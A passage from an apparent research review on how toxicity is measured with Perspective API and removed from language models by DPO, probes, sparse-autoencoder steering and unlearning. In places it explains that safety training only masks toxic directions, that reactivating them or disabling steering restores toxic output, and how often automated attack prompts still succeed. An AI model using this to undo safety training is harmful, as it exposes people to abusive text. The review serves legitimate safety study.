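Researchers also disagree about what a score means. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* (2023), a study of German tweets, interprets a score of 0.6 to mean that six in ten raters call the text toxic. Welbl and colleagues treat the score as a calibrated probability that the text is toxic. Hartmann and colleagues argue that the score does not correspond to annotator agreement or any other real-world quantity, because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic.

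That matters when toxic text is rare. Suppose a score s is the correct probability on the half-and-half dataset. In a collection where a share π of the texts is toxic, Bayes' rule gives

P(toxic) = sπ / (sπ + (1 − s)(1 − π))

If 1% of the texts in a collection are toxic, a text that scores 0.9 has about an 8% chance of being toxic. This assumes that the collection's toxic and harmless texts resemble those in Jigsaw's dataset, which is doubtful for web pages or a model's output.

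### What 241 papers used it for

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers compared it with other classifiers in 83 of them, and used it to evaluate language models in 61, to measure online discussion for social science in 50, and to filter training text in 29. The other 18 were critiques. One author sorted the papers by hand, and a language model that read the same excerpts chose the same category 80.3% of the time, so the boundaries between uses are somewhat unclear.

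Hartmann and colleagues argue that most of the comparisons with other classifiers did not test how well Perspective measured toxicity. When a benchmark was labelled for hate speech or offensive language, the result showed how closely Perspective's scores matched those labels. Benchmarks labelled for toxicity usually used Jigsaw's own annotation scheme, so good agreement showed only that Perspective had learned that scheme.

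Other researchers used the scores as measurements, sometimes of things other than toxicity. Some used the identity attack score as a proxy for hate speech, and usually acknowledged that the two differ. Hartmann and colleagues object most to papers that used the toxicity score to study hate speech, political incivility or the safety of language models without mentioning the difference. The cooking comment, for example, may be toxic, but it doesn't attack anyone for belonging to a group. A calm essay arguing that some ethnic group should lose the vote could easily get a low toxicity score, even though it attacks people for their ethnicity.

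Gervais and colleagues (2025), whom the review cites, measured one such mismatch by comparing Perspective's scores on tweets by members of the US Congress with human judgements of political incivility. The F1 score was no higher than 0.33 at any threshold they chose. (F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that are uncivil with the share of uncivil tweets that the tool flags, and a perfect classifier scores 1.) This poor score doesn't show that Perspective measured toxicity badly, since Jigsaw had not built it to measure incivility in Congress.

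### When the scorer changed

RealToxicityPrompts, the best-known test of toxicity in language models, uses Perspective both to select its prompts and to score models' output. Gehman and colleagues released it in 2020. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale, and split each into a prompt and a continuation. Researchers test a model by having it continue each prompt 25 times and scoring the results with Perspective. They usually report the highest score among the 25 continuations, averaged over prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5.

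In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues sent the same prompts to Perspective again. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) reports that the number of toxic prompts had fallen by 49%, though the counts it prints, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, give 46%. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 from non-toxic to toxic. Jigsaw had updated the model behind the service, and Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain such large changes.

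Many of the new scores look like improvements. The score fell from 0.78 to 0.02 for "Are you developing an IoT product", from 0.84 to 0.11 for the opening of a sentence about arthropods, and from 0.87 to 0.01 for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club. Some prompts with obvious swearing, which Perspective had missed in 2020, now scored high. But even if the new scores are better, results from before and after the change can't be compared.

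Changes to Perspective affected the toxicity ranking in HELM, a Stanford benchmark that tests language models on many tasks. Its maintainers scored each model's outputs when they added the model, so the ranking mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs for all 37 models in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. On HELM's main toxicity measure, 13 models' values changed and 24 models changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd. The ranks of the least toxic models hardly changed.

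A claim that a new method made a model less toxic often compares new outputs with a published score for old ones. Let S₁ be the version of Perspective behind the published score and S₂ the current one. Then

S₂(new text) − S₁(old text) = [S₂(new text) − S₂(old text)] + [S₂(old text) − S₁(old text)]

Comparing the scores of new and old text isolates a method's effect only if both were scored with the same version of Perspective API. Otherwise, part of the difference comes from Jigsaw's update, and that part can be large. For UDDIA, a detoxification method from late 2022, the average highest score fell from 33.2% to 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs. A researcher who scored a new method's outputs in 2023 and compared them with the published 33.2% could have reported an improvement of 9.6 percentage points even if the new method was no better than UDDIA.

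Researchers can't correct old scores for the Perspective update by subtracting a constant, because the update affected methods unevenly. After rescoring, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the other methods in the comparison, and DAPT looked less toxic. The safe procedure is to score all the outputs, old and new, on the same day, which will be impossible with Perspective after 31 December. If researchers saved the outputs, others can still compare them using a different classifier or human raters, but a published score will be very hard to interpret without the text that was scored.

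### Filtering, training and grading with one tool

Even a version of Perspective that never changed would cause problems if a developer used it both to choose a model's training data and to test the trained model. For example, it might wrongly give a high toxicity score to a web page with a gay couple's cheerful account of their wedding, and a low score to one with the calm essay about taking the vote away from an ethnic group.

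A developer who filters the training data with Perspective discards the text about the gay wedding and keeps the essay. The trained model is worse at writing about gay couples and has learned some of the essay's argument. Scoring the model's outputs with Perspective doesn't reveal either mistake. The toxicity score improves because the model writes about gay weddings less often, and it stays low when the model repeats the essay's argument.

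*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) describes scoring samples of 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and inserting the scores directly into the training text, as numbers or as instructions, so that the model would learn to associate text with its toxicity. Talas and Hutchings (2023), whom Hartmann and colleagues cite, found that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of its input, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation doesn't mention. If that limit applied here and the researchers sent each sample whole, most of the sample had no effect on its score.

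Other projects used Perspective to evaluate models but not to filter their training data. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) filtered the data by the probability that a language model assigned to certain trigger phrases following each document. It then tested the trained models on RealToxicityPrompts and scored their outputs with Perspective.

Welbl and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the training data and to test the models' output, and chose it as the filter partly because it closely matched the automatic test. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large public collection of web pages, after discarding pages that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 for toxicity. The strictest filter left 22% of the pages. On non-toxic prompts, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 44% without filtering to 17%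 with the strictest filter. It fell to 1% when they also used a second classifier to reject toxic outputs.

They then asked people to rate the outputs. The raters also found that the methods made the models less toxic, and they ranked the methods in largely the same order as Perspective did. But after strong detoxification, the raters judged most of the outputs with the highest Perspective scores, above 0.75, to be harmless. Among outputs from the most heavily filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

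As a model becomes less toxic, a smaller share of a toxicity scorer's flags are correct, even if the scorer works as well as before. Suppose a model writes 10,000 texts, of which 1,000 are toxic, and the scorer flags 90% of the toxic texts and 1% of the harmless ones. It flags 900 toxic texts and 90 harmless ones, so 91% of its flags are correct. If detoxification leaves only 50 toxic texts, the same scorer flags 45 of them and about 100 harmless ones, so only 31% of its flags are correct. The easiest way for a developer to lower the score further is then to stop the model from writing harmless texts that the scorer wrongly flags. Welbl and colleagues doubted that lowering the automatic scores further would make the models less toxic as judged by people.

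Welbl and colleagues' human check and their filter both still depended partly on Jigsaw. The raters used instructions adapted from Perspective's, so they tested how well Perspective applied Jigsaw's definition of toxicity, not the definition itself. The researchers filtered outputs with a classifier separate from Perspective, to avoid filtering and testing with the same tool, but they trained it on Civil Comments, a dataset whose labels Jigsaw had collected.

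In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) filtered toxic pages out of C4 at several thresholds, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on each version, and then fine-tuned each model to recognise toxic text in three other datasets. The models trained on the most heavily filtered data produced the least toxic text but were the worst at recognising it, a weakness that automatic toxicity scores cannot measure. The model that recognised it best was trained on data with the *least* toxic pages removed. The strictest filter also lowered average performance on question answering by 2.7%, though Longpre and colleagues note that the smaller amount of training data may explain this.

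### Identity terms and languages

Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw reported in 2018 that an early version of Perspective API scored harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" as toxic. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) explains that the individual labels in the training data were mostly correct, but comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were toxic more often than not. The data contained too few harmless examples for the classifier to learn that the words themselves were neutral.

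To measure the problem, Jigsaw's team listed 51 common identity terms and inserted them into template sentences, some toxic and some not. To reduce it, they added Wikipedia articles containing the terms to the training data, assuming that such articles are not toxic. They added enough that the share of toxic texts among those containing each term was about the same as in the whole dataset. Rieder and Skop judge that this works well for the listed terms but leaves open who decides which terms to list.

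Three years later, Welbl and colleagues still found "gay" in nearly a third of the high-scoring outputs from their most filtered model. But they were scoring machine-written text, which Jigsaw had not designed Perspective for, so the result doesn't mean Jigsaw's correction failed on ordinary comments. They also filtered at thresholds far below the 0.7 to 0.9 they considered advisable for moderation, and they suspected that Jigsaw had reduced bias mainly at higher scores.

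Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors roughly equally well. Filtering made it worse at both, but more so for women. Filtering also hurt the model's predictions of tweets in African-American English more than its predictions of tweets in the English that white Americans more often use.

Perspective's scores also differ between languages. Nogara and colleagues (2025), whom Hartmann and colleagues cite, found that it rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. In at least one case it underrated the toxicity of Hindi text: Ghosh and colleagues (2021) reported a score of 0.10 for an abusive Hindi word and 0.97 for the same insult in English. A developer who discarded everything above 0.5 would remove the English insult and keep the Hindi one. This language bias matters less to a study like *Collective moderation of hate,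 toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, which compares German tweets with one another.

Outsiders can measure these differences, but Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were, so nobody can tell whether a group's speech scores high because of the annotators, the instructions they followed or the comments they saw.

### Why researchers kept using it

Despite these faults, Perspective was often better than the alternatives. The filter that came with C4 discarded any page containing a word from a list of "bad words", whatever the context. Longpre and colleagues describe Perspective as far more accurate than such rules. Tonneau and colleagues (2025) tested Perspective on tweets chosen to represent a single day on Twitter. It detected hate speech very poorly, but still better than the classifiers that academics had built.

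Perspective was also free, returned scores in about a tenth of a second, and covered 18 languages. An academic group that wanted to score a million comments would have struggled to find anything comparable, and paying people to read them would have been slow, expensive, and distressing for the readers. Once a few influential studies had used Perspective, later researchers had another reason to use it, because they wanted others to be able to compare their results with earlier ones.

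Jigsaw was unusually open for a commercial provider. It published its method for measuring bias and its own failures, then ran a public competition to reduce the bias. It also released code for several tools built on Perspective, including a moderation interface that the New York Times used. According to VentureBeat, Jigsaw released the individual annotators' answers for Civil Comments so researchers could study their disagreements. It advised websites not to moderate comments automatically without human review. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this openness is one reason critics have found so much to criticise, and that closed competitors may be no better.

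To preserve some of the record, Hartmann and colleagues scored 77 datasets with Perspective between May and August 2026 and released the scores for 5.9 million texts. Researchers can use these scores to check how closely a new classifier matches Perspective as it was in 2026, but not as it was in 2020. Hartmann and colleagues have also asked Jigsaw to release the models and annotation guidelines.

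None of the replacements they examined meets their standards for both stable versions and a clear statement of what the tool measures. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it, much as Jigsaw did. Newer "guard" models let the user supply a written definition, so whoever writes it decides what counts as toxic. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's public competitions, so researchers who switch to it will still be using Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.

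## Taking toxicity out of a language model from the inside

Researchers who try to remove toxicity from a model's weights or activations also depend on labels, often Jigsaw's. They need labelled text to locate toxicity in the model, and a judge, usually another classifier, to measure how much toxic text the model still produces. Most have studied toxicity in general, so their results apply to hate speech only to the extent that their labels and judges cover it.

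### Preference training and the vectors it leaves in place

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined how a common kind of safety training makes a model less toxic. They used two older models, GPT-2 Medium and Llama-2-7B. They first trained a linear probe on 561,808 comments that Jigsaw's crowdworkers had labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly.

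They then looked for the parts of GPT-2 that push its output in the probe's direction. Each of the model's 24 layers has 4,096 neurons. Neuron i adds a fixed vector vᵢ to the activations, multiplied by a number mᵢ that depends on the text so far, so together the neurons in a layer add

m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m₄₀₉₆v₄₀₉₆

Each vector makes some words more likely and others less likely. Lee and colleagues selected the 128 vectors closest in direction to the probe. Several promoted swear words, and others promoted insults such as "delusional" and "hypocritical", or words of moral disapproval such as "shameful" and "unacceptable". One of the main directions among the 128 promoted words for sex and women's bodies, along with "girlfriends". Little of this vocabulary attacks people for belonging to a group.

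The safety training was direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which trains a finished model on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, the loss is

−log σ(β log P − β log N)

P is the probability the model now gives the preferred text, divided by the probability it gave that text before training. N is the same ratio for the rejected text, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. Both ratios start at 1, and the loss falls as the preferred text gains probability relative to the rejected one. The loss depends only on these probabilities, so any internal change that shifts them in that direction lowers it.

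Lee and colleagues made 24,576 training pairs by having GPT-2 continue Wikipedia sentences twice. GPT-2 wrote the preferred continuation normally, but for the rejected one they adjusted its activations at each word to produce text that the probe rated toxic. After training the model on these pairs, they tested it on the 1,199 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts that provoke the most toxic text and scored its continuations with Jigsaw's Perspective API. Jigsaw's idea of toxicity therefore shaped the probe, the training pairs and the test.

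DPO reduced GPT-2's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, while subtracting the probe's direction as the model ran reduced it to 0.245. DPO hardly changed the weights. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are at right angles. The toxic vectors were still there, but many tiny changes across the layers had shifted the activations so that the multipliers mᵢ for these vectors were smaller. In Llama-2, where each neuron also has a gate, DPO closed the gates on the toxic vectors.

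When Lee and colleagues reactivated the vectors, the models produced toxic text again. Given the prompt "You are such a piece of", the original GPT-2 continued with a swear word. The trained model continued with "work", but even without reactivation, its five most likely next words still included the swear word and "trash".

Later work confirmed that DPO bypasses toxicity without removing it, but revised the explanation of how. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the training on four models and again found that the weights barely changed. They then set only the most toxic neurons in each original model to their average activations after DPO. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, so those neurons don't explain most of the effect.

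| Model | Toxicity before | After DPO | Share of DPO's effect from 256 toxic neurons | Toxicity after ten-word edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% | 0.238 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% | 0.258 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% | 0.216 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% | 0.162 |

The rest of the effect came from small shifts in neurons throughout the model. After DPO, 52% to 58% of neurons contributed less along the toxic direction than before, and the others contributed more. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO only thinly masks the ability to write toxic text, and that a small disturbance almost anywhere in the model could make it write such text again.

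The last column of the table comes from an experiment that used no labelled comments. The researchers took the model's internal representations of five swear words and insults, subtracted those of "hello", "thanks", "friend", "peace" and "welcome", and used the average difference as the toxic direction. They then changed the activations of 60% of the neurons by 1% each, always away from that direction. The resulting scores were close to DPO's, but the text quality dropped somewhat.

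None of the five toxic words was a slur against a group, so a definition of toxicity that contained no hate speech was enough to cut the toxicity score by about half or more. The scores came from Detoxify, a classifier also trained on Jigsaw's data. One possible reason for the drop is that hate speech and swearing share a direction inside these models. A simpler one is that the prompts mostly provoke swearing, in which case a developer can learn very little about hate speech from a lower score.

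### Sparse autoencoders and a list of bad words

Individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward to edit. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. For activations x, it computes

h = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂h + b₂

Here h has one entry for each feature, σ sets most of the entries to zero, and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of x. Each column of W₂ is one feature's direction in activation space. Researchers train the autoencoder to reconstruct activations accurately from few features. This training requires no labels, so a definition of toxicity is first used when someone decides which features count as toxic.

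Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, made that decision with a list of profane, vulgar and derogatory words. They ran the list through GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, whose autoencoders had about 25,000 and 16,000 features respectively. In each layer they studied, they picked the five features that responded most strongly and the ten that responded to the most words. They then discarded features whose automatically generated descriptions seemed irrelevant. Each way of choosing left three to eight features per layer.

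One way to remove a feature is to set its entry in h to zero. This reduced the toxicity score by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and by 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma. Steering had a larger effect. For a feature with direction v, it replaces x with x − αv, where α sets the strength. Goyal and colleagues applied steering to every word, to whole inputs that activated a toxic feature, or only to the words that activated one.

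They used the same 1,199 prompts as Lee and colleagues and scored the outputs with Detoxify. Steering every word brought GPT-2's toxicity score almost to zero, but at those strengths nearly everything it wrote was incoherent, according to GPT-4o mini, which rated the fluency of 250 outputs. A toxicity classifier can give nonsense a very low score. Steering worked much better on Gemma, whose score fell to 0.11 with little change in fluency. Yang and colleagues measured 0.488 for the untreated model with the same prompts and classifier. Scores on seven general benchmarks hardly changed for either model.

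Goyal and colleagues wanted the model to keep its knowledge of toxic language. To check this, they asked an instruction-tuned version of Gemma about the history of a swear word and why racial slurs are harmful, and read the answers themselves. When they steered only at words that activated a toxic feature, the answers resembled the unsteered model's, except that some offensive words were censored or altered. They call this the ideal outcome.

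A model changed this way might blank out the slurs when asked to translate the Instagram caption about Arabic slurs, even though the post is about those words. The word list can't account for such cases, because it contains words without speakers or sentences. A feature that responds to a slur on the list probably responds whether the writer is attacking someone, quoting an attacker or reclaiming the word. A feature that distinguishes these uses is unlikely to be selected, because the list contains at most one of them.

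The list also misses attacks that use none of its words, such as the calm essay against an ethnic group's right to vote. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that they covered only English, that their definition leaves out hateful and extremist language, and that their selection may overlook toxicity that depends on context. Because of that definition, even a perfect result would not have shown that they had removed hate speech.

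The number of features that toxicity is split into also depends on the autoencoder. Goyal and colleagues used one with 65,000 features for Gemma, and it split toxicity into narrower features. Steering with the best single feature then left toxicity scores 0.062 higher on average, though steering with several features together reduced the gap to 0.01.

In *Redefining Experts*, Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025) tried to preserve the model's ability to recognise toxicity by editing only its last step, the matrix that turns the final activations into a score for every possible next word. They split this matrix into separate directions and used a classifier to mark toxic words in the model's own output. They then weakened the directions that were most active just before those words. They left the earlier layers unchanged, along with whatever those layers contained for recognising toxicity.

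Toxicity fell by 58%. The edit was meant to leave the model's language ability alone, but perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 3.62. (A model that always had to choose between ten equally likely words would have a perplexity of 10.) Shaik and colleagues describe the rise as minimal, but the formula they use to combine the two results into one score implies a considerable increase of nearly 60%, from about 6 to about 10.

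### Unlearning with a direction for each layer

DPO leaves the toxic vectors in place, so a developer might prefer to train directly against toxicity in the activations. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) first tried a method designed to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons. The method pushes the activations for unwanted text toward a random vector, but it reduced toxicity by only 2% to 3%.

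They suspected that no single direction represents toxicity throughout the model, so they trained a separate probe at each of many layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The cosine similarity between the probes' directions was mostly below 0.5, especially in the early layers, so the directions were usually more than 60 degrees apart. Directions from neighbouring layers were more alike, and so were those from the late layers.

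Two directions with a similarity of 0.5 are still much more alike than chance would predict, since random directions in this model's 4,096-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. Some of the difference may also come from the probes, because activations correlate with one another and two probes can predict a label about equally well with different weights. But a developer who took the direction from one layer and subtracted it at every layer would probably miss a good deal of the toxicity signal in the other layers.

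Atil and colleagues therefore trained against nine directions at once, in three early, three middle and three late layers. For each toxic text, they took the activations hᵢ at the last token in layer i and the probe's direction wᵢ for that layer. The forget loss is the average over toxic texts of

(h₁ · w₁)² + (h₂ · w₂)² + … + (h₉ · w₉)²

Each term is zero when the activations are at right angles to the probe's direction, and it grows as they move along that direction either way. A second loss keeps the model's activations on Wikipedia text pointing the same way as before. The total is

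L = L_forget + αL_retain

and the training procedure adjusts α as it goes, because the best balance differed greatly between models.

The probes learned from human labels in TRuST, a toxicity dataset that Atil and Passonneau helped create. The toxic texts for unlearning came from ParaDetox, and a classifier from the TRuST project scored the results on difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. This experiment depended less on Jigsaw than the earlier ones, but the labels that defined toxicity and the classifier used for scoring again came from the same project.

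Toxicity fell by 6% to 24% across four models. Atil and colleagues multiplied each model's freedom from toxicity by its score on a general knowledge test, adjusted for guessing. This combined score rose from 0.34 to 0.43 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.32 to 0.34 for Mistral-7B, from 0.43 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.32 to 0.35 for Olmo3-7B. They report the largest reductions in toxicity for Mistral and Llama, so Mistral's small gain on the combined score suggests that it lost some general knowledge.

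The models' outputs became less toxic even though the loss did not always have its intended effect on their activations. In Olmo, the forget loss rose sharply in the late layers during training, and in Qwen it passed 80 in some late layers. The activations for toxic text in those layers had moved further along the probe's direction.

Even a forget loss of zero would not guarantee erasure. Suppose toxic texts average 2 along some direction and harmless ones average −3. Training could move the toxic texts to 0 and leave the harmless ones at −3, and a probe with a cut-off at −1.5 might still separate them well. LEACE prevents this by giving both classes the same average, which Atil and colleagues' loss does not require.

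### Adding toxic data to make toxicity easier to remove

Filtering toxic pages out of the training data may make these later methods harder to apply. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by training small versions of the same model with different amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content.

Their reasoning starts from the fact that a model has to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions. Some concepts therefore have to share directions, and a rare concept may get a direction that overlaps heavily with others. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

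Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

Each v is a direction of length 1, so the result lies between 0 and 1. If toxicity has high entanglement, subtracting its direction also disturbs something unrelated, so the developer has to stop before removing much of the toxicity.

Li and colleagues first tried this on a toy model that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions. Even the best possible arrangement would have an average entanglement of 0.43. When one group of patterns was rare in the training data, it was more entangled than the others, but the gap shrank as the researchers added examples.

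Li and colleagues then trained Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of the web collection C4. They added 4chan text in steps of five percentage points, from 0% to 25%. They treated C4 as almost entirely clean and 4chan as almost entirely toxic, without labelling individual posts.

Probes tested how well the models represented toxicity. They were trained on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about 13 demographic groups, labeled by human annotators. ToxiGen is closer to hate speech than most of the data in these experiments. Probes on the model trained with 25% 4chan text were about one percentage point more accurate on average than those on the clean model. The most accurate probes matter more than the average, because steering used only the 30 parts of the model where probes worked best. The model trained with 4chan text had more parts with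 very accurate probes.

Perspective then scored the models' continuations of prompts from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts on a scale of 0 to 100. Prediction loss on ordinary web text measured damage to the models, with lower values better.

| 4chan share | Steering | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
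| 0% | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on some 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it was much less toxic than the clean model, at almost the same prediction loss. On ToxiGen, it was less toxic with weak steering than the clean model was with strong steering. The 4chan data also helped with DPO, after which the ToxiGen score was 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the model with 10% 4chan text. With ordinary fine-tuning on good examples, the 4chan data improved the score by only about two points.

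Steering worked best when about 10% of the training text came from 4chan. Beyond that, the steered models became more toxic again, though they stayed less toxic than the clean model. DPO's toxicity scores were lowest at 10% or 15%, depending on the test, and were higher at 20%. Li and colleagues don't precisely explain the reversal, and they say that developers of other models would have to find the best share by experiment. The models with more 4chan text were also trained on more text in total, but this alone would not explain the reversal.

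Toxicity was thus easier to suppress in a model that had learned more about it, which fits Longpre and colleagues' finding that filtered models are worse at recognising toxic text. But that knowledge stays in the model, so anyone who obtained the weights could switch the steering off and would have a more toxic model than if the developer had used clean data. Attackers can also get around steering without changing the weights. When given automatically generated attack prompts, the strongly steered 4chan model gave harmful answers 38.5% of the time, compared with 46% for the strongly steered clean model.

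Adding 4chan text could make the toxicity direction cleaner without making it fairer. Slurs on 4chan are mostly hostile, so the added text could strengthen the model's association between slurs and hostility. Steering might then suppress reclaimed uses more thoroughly.

### What detoxification did to African American English

The experiments described so far measured side effects on Wikipedia sentences, general web text and standard benchmarks, where damage to one group's way of writing could easily go unnoticed. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested for this damage directly, applying older detoxification methods to GPT-2 Medium.

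One method trained the model further on harmless comments. Another, PPLM, used a toxicity classifier to nudge the model's activations at every word. A third, GeDi, used a second, smaller model to adjust each word's probability. The fourth generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic. All four relied on the Civil Comments labels, which Jigsaw's crowdworkers produced.

Xu and colleagues compared harmless tweets in African American English with equivalent tweets in white-aligned English, which white Americans use more often. They also collected harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minorities. Before detoxification, perplexity was already about three times as high on African American English as on white-aligned English. That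 ratio rose to almost 400 at an extreme setting of GeDi, and the gap widened with strength for every method they measured this way.

They also gave the models the first halves of 100 tweets, 50 in each dialect, and asked crowdworkers to compare the continuations with the original GPT-2's. All the methods reduced toxicity, but they also made the models more likely to change the subject when the tweet was in African American English. When crowdworkers judged which continuation stayed on topic better, they chose GeDi's half as often for these tweets as for the others.

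Xu and colleagues attribute the damage to the labels the classifiers were trained on. The classifiers had learned to treat identity words as signs of toxicity, as an early version of Perspective did. They had learned to treat the dialect the same way, because crowdworkers who don't know it often mistake it for abuse. Part of the general loss of quality occurred because the methods were trained on news comments but tested on tweets.

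Xu and colleagues may have made the bias worse by the way they prepared the labels. They dropped every comment that between 10% and 50% of annotators had called toxic, because agreement on it was low. A harmless comment in African American English was therefore kept as toxic if six in ten annotators misread it, but dropped if four in ten did, even though it could have taught the classifier that the dialect is harmless. They also used Perspective to select the harmless tweets for the test, which probably excluded some of the tweets that classifiers are most likely to misjudge.

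Welbl and colleagues found the same pattern later in 2021 when they filtered training data. Both results come from models far weaker than current ones. But the newer methods in this section still get their directions from toxicity labels or lists of offensive words, so a developer who uses them would need to repeat Xu and colleagues' comparison.

### Do rival definitions share a core?

People who disagree about reclaimed slurs still agree about many other posts, such as calls to attack a religious minority. A developer might argue that these people's definitions of hate speech must therefore share a core, that the model represents this core as a single direction, and that removing this direction makes the choice of annotators fairly unimportant.

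In *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*, Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021) gave early evidence for a shared direction. They used a classifier to find and mask the words that made sentences toxic, so that "you're a complete idiot" became "you're a complete ___". They then compared BERT's activations before and after masking, and found a small set of directions that accounted for the differences. When they removed these directions, almost no sign of toxicity remained, and the result held for several collections of text.

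The collections were Wikipedia comments, Civil Comments and RealToxicityPrompts, which all rely on Jigsaw's labels or Perspective's scores. Wang and colleagues also kept only clear cases. For instance, their toxic examples from Civil Comments were only those that more than 75% of annotators had called toxic. Their evidence therefore supports a core of toxicity under one definition, on posts that few people dispute.

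Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) seem to offer stronger support in *Death by a Thousand Directions*. They trained a separate probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 55 kinds of harmful request, including racial hate, weapons, employment scams and tax planning. The probes were about 90% accurate. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation in the probes' weights, measured by squared length. If the probes for racial hate and tax planning share a direction, probes for two groups' definitions of hate speech surely would too.

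The trouble is that all 55 probes used the same harmless examples for comparison. Each learned to separate 10 harmful prompts of its own kind from the same 10 ordinary instructions. The direction for kind k is therefore roughly

wₖ = c + uₖ

where c is what separates all the harmful prompts from the ordinary ones and uₖ is what is peculiar to kind k. Suppose c has length 5 and each uₖ has length 1, with all of them at right angles to one another. Then c accounts for 25/26 of the total squared length, or 96%, even though everything that distinguishes racial hate from tax planning is in the remaining 4%.

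The shared part may also have little to do with harm. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so c would include any difference in style between them. On new datasets, the probes' average accuracy fell to 65%. Shah and colleagues found that the four words that most strongly triggered the racial hate probe in one layer were "quantify", "wants", "within" and "better". The probes' directions also grouped by subject no better than chance.

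Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe. It was still about 87% accurate, which shows that much of the information remained. When they removed all 55 directions while the model answered 100 harmful requests, the number of answers that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judged safe rose only from 89 to 91. Steering the model strongly along the main direction instead made nearly all its answers safe. The direction is therefore useful for controlling this model, perhaps because it tracks which requests the model should refuse. But it covers tax planning as well as racial hate, so it is much too general to define hate speech.

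Even removing a real core would not settle the disagreement, because the difference between the groups would stay in the activations, as it does after erasing the average of their labels. That difference could easily go unnoticed. Suppose the groups' directions are c + u and c − u, where c represents what they agree on and u represents reclaimed slurs. If c and u again have lengths of 5 and 1, the two directions have a cosine similarity of 24/26, or 0.92, and look almost identical.

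Toxicity also seems to have several directions even under a single definition. Yang and colleagues looked at the three main directions among GPT-2's toxic vectors and found that many neurons pushed toward toxicity along one direction and away from it along another. After DPO, the same neuron could contribute less toxicity of one kind and more of another.

Shah and colleagues' 55 categories cover different subjects within one scheme, so comparing them doesn't tell us how far rival definitions of one subject overlap. A direct test would use a set of posts in which two groups had both labelled every post. The researcher would train one probe on each group's labels, remove the direction the two probes share, and check whether a new probe could still pick out the posts that only one group condemns.

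## Reclaimed slurs and dialect: how labels depend on who gives them

Researchers have tested how far labels depend on the annotator by asking different kinds of people to rate the same posts. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist they found each of 15 posts. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people, such as one asking why there is no white history month. Five were ordinary posts in African American English, and five contained swearing but attacked nobody.

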